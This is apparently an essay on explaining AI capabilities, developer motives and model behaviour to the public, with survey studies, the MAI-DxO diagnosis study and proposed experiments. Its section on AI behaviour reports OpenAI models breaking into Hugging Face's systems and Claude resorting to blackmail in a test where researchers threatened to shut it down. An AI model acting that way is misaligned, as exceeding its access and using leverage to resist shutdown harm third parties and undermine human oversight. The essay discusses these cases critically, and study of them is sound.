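Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but no test shows why a chief executive issued a warning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei has since softened this and now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce. Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his message in a similar way, and both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. The reason for the change is not on record. They may have noticed that AI has had little effect on employment so far, or they may want to reassure investors, or both.

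However, much of what people call motive is conduct, such as lobbying, making promises and publishing documents, which others can check against the facts. For example, companies publish system cards that describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and human interventions behind it. The magazine suggests that OpenAI did this because scary stories are good advertising. A survey could score people's beliefs about whether the card left out these details, but not their beliefs about why.

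Accusations about developers' conduct, like the claim that AI can "write software", are hard to check without details. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Fortune (2026) reports that critics such as the journalist Taylor Lorenz asked for specific instances of negligence and pointed out that Coxon had given none.

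Capabilities can be hidden as well. Axios notes that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months ahead, so their warnings are often about progress that outsiders cannot see.

Outsiders can sometimes check a claim about what a model can do without access to the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from general release. One attack breaks a weaker version of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. Someone without access to Mythos can run the attack code and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The other attack only speeds up breaking a shortened version of AES, a very widely used form of encryption. This result is harder to verify because, even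 with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement.

An answer key can therefore include some capabilities of unreleased models, as long as the company publishes a result that others can test.

### Warnings as marketing

Kagan-Kans thinks many left-wing American writers have based their beliefs about AI on their dislike of AI companies. The novelist Cory Doctorow, for example, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In autumn 2025, the magazine *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement "will stall", but three much stronger models came out within weeks.

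These examples show that distrust and dismissal often go together, but they don't show that the distrust came first. People who have concluded that chatbots don't work have good reason to think the companies selling them are dishonest. The linguist Emily Bender, whose ideas many of these writers repeat, started from a theory of language in which a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean.

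In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender also calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from the beginning. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, because they needed a name that would cover their varied interests, appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Bender argues that the name still misleads people by suggesting that one flexible technology folds proteins, plays chess and translates languages, when separate systems do these things.

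Her history is a good reason to specify which system a claim is about, as any answer key must. But the origin of a name doesn't affect what a model scored, so her history is no reason to doubt a particular test result. The point about separate systems is also weaker than it was for earlier AI. Protein-folding software is still a separate system, but a single frontier model now solves hard mathematics problems, writes programs and answers questions about photographs.

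Others are suspicious of the companies' warnings. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender describes the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from harm to workers and the environment. After Amodei repeated a warning about jobs just as Anthropic unveiled a model for a few partners, even his competitor Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less careful carmakers exist. Newport is right that this would be absurd, but most people who heard such an announcement would want the trucks inspected, and few would assume that the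 danger was invented.

It is reasonable to discount what an interested source says. Kagan-Kans himself quotes the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who points out that the technology industry spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies. How far should the discount go? Suppose a person thinks a claimed capability is as likely to be real as not. If it is real, the company will announce it 95% of the time. If it isn't, the company will still announce it 60% of the time, because the announcement helps sales. After hearing the announcement, the person should calculate:

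chance that the capability is real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

Suppose instead that an independent tester reports the capability, and that this tester would report it only 5% of the time if the system lacked it. The same calculation then gives a 95% probability that the system has the capability.

The company's announcement is therefore much weaker evidence than the tester's result, but it is still evidence. It would make the capability less likely to be real only if companies were more likely to announce capabilities they lack than ones they have, and a desire for sales alone wouldn't cause that. Once the tester has confirmed the claim, the company's motives hardly matter. Someone who also counted the announcement would be 97% sure the capability is real, and someone who ignored it would be 95% sure. Where a good independent test exists, a communicator can cite it and leave the argument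 about motives for later.

Distrust of AI companies also doesn't always lead people to think AI is weak. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. That would be strange if most people who distrust the companies thought the technology was a sham.

### Where the distrust comes from

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that exaggerated talk of danger has damaged trust in the whole field. He writes that much of this talk comes from leading AI companies that want their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful, and that a significant part of the public now thinks AI could end the world as a result. He also mentions the temptation to use fear to get laws passed against competing products such as open-source models.

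Amodei disagrees about the cause. In an August 2026 post, which Willison reproduces, he writes that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and that its causes go back decades. He doesn't think a cheerful marketing campaign would help, since most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and writes that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He adds that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises.

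Both men have something to gain from their explanations. Ng's company teaches people to use AI, so public enthusiasm is good for its business, and Amodei is defending his own warnings. The available figures don't show whose explanation is right. Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI fell after rising for two years. Decades-old distrust can't fully explain a recent fall, but fear of losing one's job could explain it just as well as talk of catastrophe. Ng cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. These figures don't show whether warnings from AI companies contributed to the difference.

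If Amodei is right, explaining what AI can do won't restore trust in the companies that make it. Explanations could still be useful, because people can learn what AI does well without trusting those companies.

### Agreeing about AI, disagreeing about its effects

Accurate beliefs about capabilities should improve decisions, but two people who agree on what AI can do may still expect it to have very different effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of disagreement matters for economic forecasts.

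A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took participants eight hours on average. They read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast economic growth, employment and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

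The economists disagreed widely about AI progress. On average they gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, but a quarter of them gave it less than 17% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. To find out how much this affected their economic forecasts, Karger and colleagues combined all the forecasts into one distribution and split its variance:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

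They then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them:

| Source of variance in the economists' forecasts | Annual GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
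| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Individual uncertainty was by far the largest part of the variance. Disagreement among the economists made up 16.4% of the variance for growth, and almost all of that disagreement was about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

A rough calculation shows why. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and a quarter gave it 6.7% or less, a gap of about 13 percentage points. The median growth forecast was 3.3% a year in the rapid scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so moving 13 points of probability from moderate to rapid would raise expected growth by only about 0.1 percentage points (0.13 × 0.7). Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread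 of 1.6 points. In their written explanations, the economists most often said that businesses would take a long time to adopt AI, as they had with electricity and personal computers.

The method counts some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about effects. Participants gave full ranges for the rapid scenario but not for the other two, so the analysis combines slow and moderate and counts disagreement about which will happen in the second row of the table. This can't account for much of the 16.1%, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A bigger worry is that each scenario covers everything from programming to household robots, so two economists may have imagined different AI systems from the same description. Karger and colleagues judge from the written explanations that this had a limited effect.

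The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that people disagree about the AI, not the economics. The two findings may describe different debates. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress. An economist arguing with someone who expects AI to do nearly all research by 2030 may well be arguing mainly about capabilities.

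The survey also shows that people with similar forecasts can hold very different political views. The public and the economists gave the three scenarios similar probabilities, and their median forecasts of growth by 2030 were 2.4% and 2.5% a year. Yet 57% of the public supported a government programme that guarantees a job to anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of the economists. Correcting beliefs about AI would do little to close that gap.

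Catherine Bracy argues in *The Critics are Right* that it "doesn't really matter" politically whether human-level AI is near, because the technology is already changing society. That is a good argument for having a policy now, but how large the policy should be still depends on capabilities. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was that 59% of adults would be in the labour force in the slow scenario and 55% in the rapid one, a difference of about ten million people. Beliefs about AI progress explain little of the economists' disagreement, but the progress itself could have a large effect on the labour force.

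The study therefore weakens the claim that accurate beliefs about capabilities lead to better policy choices. It does not strengthen the case for explaining motives first, because none of the four sources of variance concerns developers' intentions. After capabilities, the most useful thing to explain to voters and officials is how quickly employers adopt AI and what happens to their workers.

For other decisions, a company's conduct matters more than its model's abilities. According to Pew Research Center, one in five US adults uses chatbots for medical advice, and 71% expect the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. A patient deciding whether to upload a scan needs to know how well the chatbot reads scans. They also need to know what the company will do with the image, and an accurate belief about the chatbot's abilities doesn't help them with that.

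### A capability whose details are secret

The public has had to judge a capability that it couldn't check. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

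*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that preceded the statement. On Monday, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

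The joint statement contains several claims, and the public can check some of them better than others:

| Claim | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Very little until someone publishes the methods |
| The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public | Watch for attacks, though their absence proves little |
| The US government's new encryption standards don't share these weaknesses | Test the standards, which are public |
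| Both companies will move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned | Check in mid-2027 |

Knowing the companies' motives wouldn't tell people how to correct the claims they can't check. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) explains that both companies want to convince investors that their business is sound and growing fast, and governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. A company might exaggerate the weaknesses its models found to look powerful, or play them down to avoid panic or new restrictions. The same motives could therefore lead a suspicious reader to conclude either that the weaknesses are trivial or that they are far worse than the companies admit.

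Other people's conduct is better evidence. Caputo and colleagues report that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade faster. Apple and Microsoft gain little from making Anthropic's models look impressive, and replacing encryption is expensive. But the companies' support doesn't prove that the AI findings are serious, because quantum computers were already a reason to upgrade. The government's warning isn't fully independent, since it drew on the AI companies' disclosures. The NSA employs people who could verify such findings, but it hasn't published an assessment that outsiders can examine.

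For many decisions, this uncertainty doesn't matter. Suppose that upgrading early would cost a bank $1 million and that being caught by an attack would cost it $50 million. Upgrading early is worthwhile if it prevents an attack that is more than 2% likely. A manager who suspects a publicity stunt and puts the risk at 10% should therefore upgrade early, as should one who fully believes the developer and puts it at 60%.

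An answer key from that week could include the question of whether Anthropic and OpenAI had published the methods behind their joint announcement (they had not), but it shouldn't include the statement "AI can break the encryption that banks use". In cases like this, it makes sense to explain first who made the claim, what they have shown and what they have withheld, because there is little else anyone can explain accurately.

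### How AI systems behave

An AI system's behaviour is distinct from its capabilities and from its developer's motives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The incident shows that the models were capable of breaking into another company's systems, and that they behaved in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, which concerns the company's conduct rather than the models' behaviour.

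People who confuse a developer's intentions with its models' behavior can misjudge both. They may assume that OpenAI's models will never attack anyone because they trust the company's intentions, or assume that OpenAI ordered the attack when they hear about it. Teaching people what the models can do wouldn't correct either mistake, because neither is about capabilities.

Misleading news about behaviour can spread just as easily as hype about ability. Ng's example is a study in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when researchers threatened to shut it down. Ng writes that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the model into this, and that news reports left many people with a wildly exaggerated idea of how often AI schemes. Such a test can show that a model will blackmail someone under certain conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. A statement about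 behaviour should therefore include the model's instructions and how often it acted that way, along with the details that any capability claim needs.

### An experiment to compare the corrections

None of the evidence so far shows whether people benefit more from learning about capabilities or about the companies. A survey experiment could test this by randomly giving each participant one of four texts, each of which takes two minutes to read:

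- **Capabilities:** tasks that AI does better than most people think, and tasks that it does worse.
- **Company conduct:** promises that AI companies have kept and broken, and facts that they have published and left out.
- **AI behaviour:** what models have done without instructions, and how often they did it in tests.
- **An unrelated subject,** for comparison.

The second text has to be about developers' conduct because beliefs about their motives can't be scored against known answers. Both texts should come from the same independent source, and each should include facts that would please supporters of AI companies and facts that would please critics, so that the experiment doesn't compare a flattering text with a hostile one.

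Afterwards, everyone would judge new claims about AI, half of them true. The survey would randomly attribute each claim to an AI company or to an independent tester. If the text about conduct made people reject false company claims while still accepting true ones, suspicion would have helped them tell the two apart. If they rejected true and false company claims equally often, this would support Kagan-Kans's worry that thinking about motives first leads people to dismiss true claims.

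Participants would also make two decisions for small payments. In the first, they would choose which of several tasks to give to an AI model. In the second, they would choose a chatbot for an imaginary patient who doesn't want the company to keep any medical records. The text about capabilities would probably help more with the first decision, and the text about conduct with the second. Researchers should include both kinds of decision, because including only one would give one of the texts an advantage. They could also ask about regulation, but they shouldn't score those answers as right or wrong.

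Suppose the results show that the text about capabilities raises the share of correct beliefs about capabilities by 10 percentage points and the share of good decisions by 4 points. The text about conduct raises the share of correct beliefs about conduct by 20 points and the share of good decisions by 4 points. The texts would be equally useful to a journalist with two minutes to fill. But decisions improved by 0.4 points for each point of improvement in beliefs about capabilities, compared with 0.2 points for beliefs about conduct. If each text influenced decisions only through the beliefs it was meant to correct, this would suggest that beliefs about capabilities matter more but are harder to change.

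## Describing capabilities to the public and testing the result

Most people learn about AI from a headline, a video or a colleague, so a claim that fills several lines of an answer key has to fit into a sentence or two. Readers will guess at any missing details, and the writer has to work out which ones they would get wrong.

Before drafting a description, it helps to note seven details: the task, the system, the date, the human comparison, the failure rate, who has access, and what the result does not show. A medical study published in *Science* in October 2026 is a good one to practice on. It tested MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illnesses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study on the day it was published, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main results. On very hard cases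 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

### From a study to a statement

A writer describing the task needs to know how the test worked. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains an earlier version. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the physician or AI system orders a test that the patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

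| Detail | MAI-DxO | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosing simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests | It treats real patients |
| System | MAI-DxO, which uses a language model to imitate a panel of doctors | It is the chatbot on their phone |
| Date | October 2026 | It describes AI at whatever time they read it |
| Human comparison | General physicians working alone, with reference works | It beat specialists or whole hospital teams |
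| Failure rate | 17% on very hard cases, 20% on more typical emergency cases | It is almost never wrong |
| Access | Microsoft plans to study it with patients at a Boston hospital | Anyone can consult it today |
| What the result does not show | Whether patients would be better off | Their own doctor should use it |

The choice of human comparison changes the result most. Physicians without reference works scored 22% on the very hard cases. MAI-DxO was 3.8 times as accurate as they were, but 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up. The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult, and a family doctor would normally send such a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison for an AI system is one physician or a hospital team.

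Describing the system also takes care. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with only basic instructions, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which ran on o3, scored 85.5%. The physicians averaged 20%, so most of the system's lead over them came from a language model that was also available to others. A report that credits only Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors could lead readers to underrate ordinary models.

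A good writer names the limitation most likely to mislead readers instead of saying vaguely that "more research is needed". None of the patients in the 2025 test was healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who didn't have one. If ten of 1,000 hypothetical patients had a rare disease, a system that found 83% of the sick and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about eight people with the disease and 50 without it. Only about one in seven of the people flagged would have the disease, even though the system's score of 83% would be accurate.

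With these details in hand, the writer can produce a short statement:

*In an October 2026 study, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than general physicians working alone. On very hard cases, it was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test whether the system helps real patients, and Microsoft plans to try it in a hospital.*

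The hospital plan only partly covers access. Before publishing, the writer should ask Microsoft whether anyone outside the company can use the system.

### Three headlines

A headline has room for two or three of the seven details. The same study could produce any of these:

- **Inflated:** "AI is now twice as good as doctors"
- **Dismissive:** "Microsoft's AI doctor gets one in five emergency cases wrong"
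- **Accurate:** "AI beats general physicians at diagnosing simulated patients"

The inflated headline presents one part of a doctor's work as the whole job and general physicians as all doctors. Its ratio also comes from the very hard cases, while on the more typical ones MAI-DxO was 1.7 times as accurate.

The dismissive headline gives the correct failure rate but omits that physicians got more than half of the same kind of cases wrong. It also lets readers assume the cases were real emergencies. Each headline uses a true number, so a fact-checker who looked only at the numbers could approve both.

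The accurate headline has no numbers, and the scores appear in the first paragraph. It keeps the words "general" and "simulated" because they prevent the most serious misunderstandings.

Real headlines varied in the same way. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) mentioned the simulation but not the type of doctor. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, attributed the claim to Microsoft and specified the type of doctor, but the title shown in browsers, "Microsoft AI tool diagnoses complex cases twice as well as doctors", omitted both details. The full headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ended with "Than Real Doctors", although the page's summary mentioned generalist physicians and simulation.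 Reuters' headline, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), compared the tool to a doctor without ranking it above doctors. The article's opening sentence specified general physicians and complex cases but not that the patients were simulated.

Verbs can mislead too. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers who speak to the public to explain what words such as "predict" or "reason" mean in context, or to choose a word that doesn't suggest thought. In the MAI-DxO study, for example, "diagnose" meant naming a disease from a case file. Wilson also advises against correcting every metaphor, since people use such metaphors even for lamps and umbrellas. This is sensible advice for a writer with little space, who can do more good by adding the word "simulated" than by arguing about whether software can diagnose anything.

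### Describing what comes next

Statements about near-term capability need separate treatment because they mix measurements with guesses. The time horizons that METR measures on software tasks can illustrate four kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | In May 2026, the best model METR had tested had an 80% time horizon of about three hours | A fault in the test |
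| Trend | In METR's earlier results, horizons doubled about every four months | A different choice of models or tasks |
| Extrapolation | If horizons double every four to eight months, the best will be 9 to 25 hours in May 2027 | Progress speeding up or slowing down |
| Forecast | In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the median expert in 2030 | Poor judgment about what drives progress |

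A trend describes the past. An extrapolation extends the trend into the future, and a forecast is an estimate of how likely the trend is to continue. News stories often go from trend to forecast in one sentence, as in "AI doubles every four months and will do a week's work by next year". Readers then can't tell that the first half is a finding and the second half is someone's opinion.

The writer should also explain that the range of 9 to 25 hours covers only two assumptions about the pace of progress. Otherwise, readers will take the ends as the worst and best possible cases. A forecaster's 80% range is a stronger claim, since it should contain the outcome four times out of five.

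An average forecast hides disagreement among experts, which is different from the uncertainty of any one expert. For example, summarizing the LEAP experts' forecast about famous mathematics problems as "Experts think it is 60% likely" would suggest an agreement that didn't exist. "Half of the experts gave a chance between 30% and 81%" shows the disagreement and is only a little longer.

Forecasts, like measurements, need dates. Many of the forecasters in the last row of the table probably answered before METR published the measurement in the first row. A journalist who quoted their medians in December 2026 without saying when the forecasts were made would be presenting old opinions as current ones.

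Wilson recommends moderating the public's expectations, arguing that disappointment has led to past collapses in AI funding, known as AI winters. This history is a good reason not to promise too much, but moderating expectations as a general rule would have made people less accurate about mathematics in 2026, when even most experts had expected too little of AI. Communicators should move expectations towards the evidence, whether that means raising or lowering them.

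### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) is the best-known test of whether stating uncertainty reduces readers' trust. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, people read facts such as official statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as that the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges, which writers often leave out for fear of losing readers' trust, reduced it less.

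If we treat the 304 very hard cases used to test MAI-DxO as a random sample of such cases, its score of 83% has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the writer can put "83% (79% to 87%)". This range accounts only for chance in which cases were included, so the writer needs a separate sentence to explain the difference between a simulation and a hospital.

Those experiments weren't about AI, and people may react differently to a company's claims than to a government's statistics. The chatbot experiment by Steyvers and colleagues offers some indirect support, since expressions of doubt that matched the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is good if readers lose confidence in doubtful claims but a problem if they also lose confidence in well-supported claims from the same writer, so an experiment would have to measure the two separately.

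### Demonstrations and lists of blunders

A live demonstration lets people see a capability for themselves, without having to understand a benchmark or trust a company's summary. Its weakness is selection. A presenter who can try a task ten times in private will usually have a success to show, even if the model mostly fails. With a model that succeeds one time in five, the chance of at least one success is:

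1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Demonstrations can lead audiences to overrate AI, and lists of blunders can lead them to underrate it, even when every example is real. A model that gets 99.99% of its answers right will still make 100 mistakes in a million answers, which is enough to fill a long article.

The way people generalise makes this worse. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that answered a question about moral philosophy correctly but couldn't apply moral reasoning. Someone who saw only the correct answer would expect too much of the model. In the study, mistakes changed participants' minds more often than successes did, so a short list of mistakes may shape opinion more than a successful demonstration of the same length.

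A fairer demonstration uses tasks that the presenter chose at random before running the model, and shows every attempt. If the model succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the presenter should also quote the rate from a larger test.

Showing a success next to a failure corrects the most obvious bias and works well for a model whose abilities are uneven. A presenter could show GPT-6 Astra solving a hard mathematics problem and then failing a puzzle that most people can solve. But one of each may suggest that the model succeeds half the time, so the audience also needs its success rate on each kind of task.

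The evidence for this approach is indirect. After watching Anthis and colleagues' diagram tool succeed and fail, participants bid more for a reliable version than for an unreliable one, but the experiment didn't compare showing people both successes and failures with showing them only successes.

### Comparisons with human work

Most readers understand "it does in minutes what takes a programmer an hour" better than a benchmark score. But comparing an AI with a person can lead readers to assume that it has the person's other abilities too. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that when the media report that GPT-4 has passed the bar exam, readers come to expect it to be as generally capable as a human, although the exam may be a poor test of anything but humans. The model's fluent conversation then reinforces that expectation.

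The paper doesn't measure that effect, but experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux make it plausible, because their participants expected problems that are hard for people to be hard for ChatGPT too. A comparison is safer if the next sentence names a related task that the system does worse than a person. For example, a writer in 2023 who reported that a model had passed the bar exam could have added that the same model sometimes invented court cases.

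### Expert statements

Readers who can't judge a technical claim themselves can still learn what experts think of it. The most ambitious attempt to report expert opinion on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Around 100 experts contribute to it, and about 30 countries, plus the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominate its advisory panel. Because the contributors come from different countries and institutions, readers who distrust AI companies have less reason to dismiss the report as marketing.

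Evidence from other subjects suggests that such statements have a limited effect. A 2022 review by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments, many of them about climate change. Telling people that scientists agreed changed their beliefs about what scientists think much more than their beliefs about the facts.

Experts agree far less about AI's future than climate scientists do about the cause of global warming, so a consensus statement about AI has to leave out the disputed forecasts or describe the dispute. Such a statement also goes out of date quickly. The report's second edition came out in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. Shorter updates had already come out in late 2025 because a yearly report couldn't keep up. An expert statement is a good source for facts that change slowly, such as why test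 results don't always carry over to real work, but a poor source for the current record on a benchmark.

### What facts can change

All of these methods supply information, and critics of science communication have long objected that information doesn't win people over. They criticise the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and will view it more favourably once they are taught the facts.

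There is strong evidence against the idea that people who know more about science and technology like them much more. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Nick Allum and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between what people know about science and how much they like it. The American surveys of AI are further evidence, since young adults have heard more about AI than older people but are less hopeful about it.

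However, the deficit model is a claim about attitudes, so its failure doesn't mean that people can't learn facts. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump about crime and jobs. Their paper, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), reports that the corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but hardly changed what anyone thought of him.

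The same can happen with AI, and it would still be a success. A translator who hates AI and believes it can't handle a routine contract might learn that it can, and decide to train as a court interpreter. She may hate AI as much as before, or more, but her plan is better informed. A campaign that made her like AI without correcting her belief would not have helped her.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about human extinction had the least. This result is useful to campaigners, but the test does not measure whether a message is true, so a communicator who relied on it to choose messages might mobilise people with a false claim.

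### What recent experiments found

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave people information about AI, though few of them could check whether the information made people more accurate.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest effect. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how language models learn from data, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Afterwards, participants rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

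People who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos changed people's feelings about the models and their trust in them, but not which capacities they attributed to them. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the companion video's most important effect.

A second study with 604 people, nine months later, confirmed the main result and also tested behaviour. Participants used a language model's responses to look up facts, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on responses that contradicted themselves. A short explanation of how the technology works seems to have made people more alert to a visible fault, but the study doesn't show that they could recognise a wrong answer that was fluent and consistent.

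Texts can also change opinions quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, they rated AI's impact on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, but their answers about whether AI will replace human workers barely changed. The analysis compared these readers' answers before and after reading, but didn't compare them with the answers of people who had read something else. The neutral articles in the same experiment also lowered some ratings, so part of the change may have come from reading about AI for half an hour, regardless of what the articles said.

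The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity was 70% afterward. People who attend such a talk aren't typical, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Without a similar group that didn't attend, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of the arguments.

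*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has a stronger design. Participants first stated their belief about a topic and their general trust in AI, and a random half then read a short warning. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their mind, and answered the same questions again. The warning helped people resist the chatbot. One of the studies also had a third group, whose warning included the motives of the particular chatbot they were about to talk to. The same method could therefore test whether information about developers' motives adds anything to information about AI.

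Two larger projects connect beliefs about AI with politics. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their factual knowledge of AI and their beliefs about its economic effects, so the survey can show whether people who know more also expect different effects. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a trial that ran in June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and varied two other features, for 12 combinations in total. Its main outcomes are expectations about work and income, views on policy, and whether people sign up to learn new skills. The sign-up measure improves on most surveys because it records behavior. But none of the main outcomes measures knowledge of what AI can do, so a change in expectations could come from a better or worse understanding of AI.

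Together, these experiments show that a few minutes of video or text can change what people think AI is, how they feel about it and sometimes how they use it. Researchers have yet to test whether an accurate statement about what AI can do leaves people with more accurate beliefs a month later.

### A trial of two explanations

A suitable trial could compare a written statement with a demonstration. The written statement would describe MAI-DxO and three or four other results in the form set out above. The demonstration would be a video of AI attempting randomly chosen tasks, successes and failures included, with the overall success rate on screen. Two separate coin tosses would decide who gets what:

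| | Demonstration | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|
| **Written statement** | Both explanations | Statement only |
| **Unrelated text** | Demonstration only | Control group |

Afterwards, everyone judges 12 claims, half of them true, so that the score reflects discrimination and not credulity. Half of the claims should be about results in the material and half about tasks that it never mentioned:

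- **In the material, true:** "In a 2026 study, an AI system diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than general physicians."
- **In the material, false:** "The study showed that patients recovered faster when AI diagnosed them."
- **Not in the material, true:** "In 2026, AI could complete most programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour."
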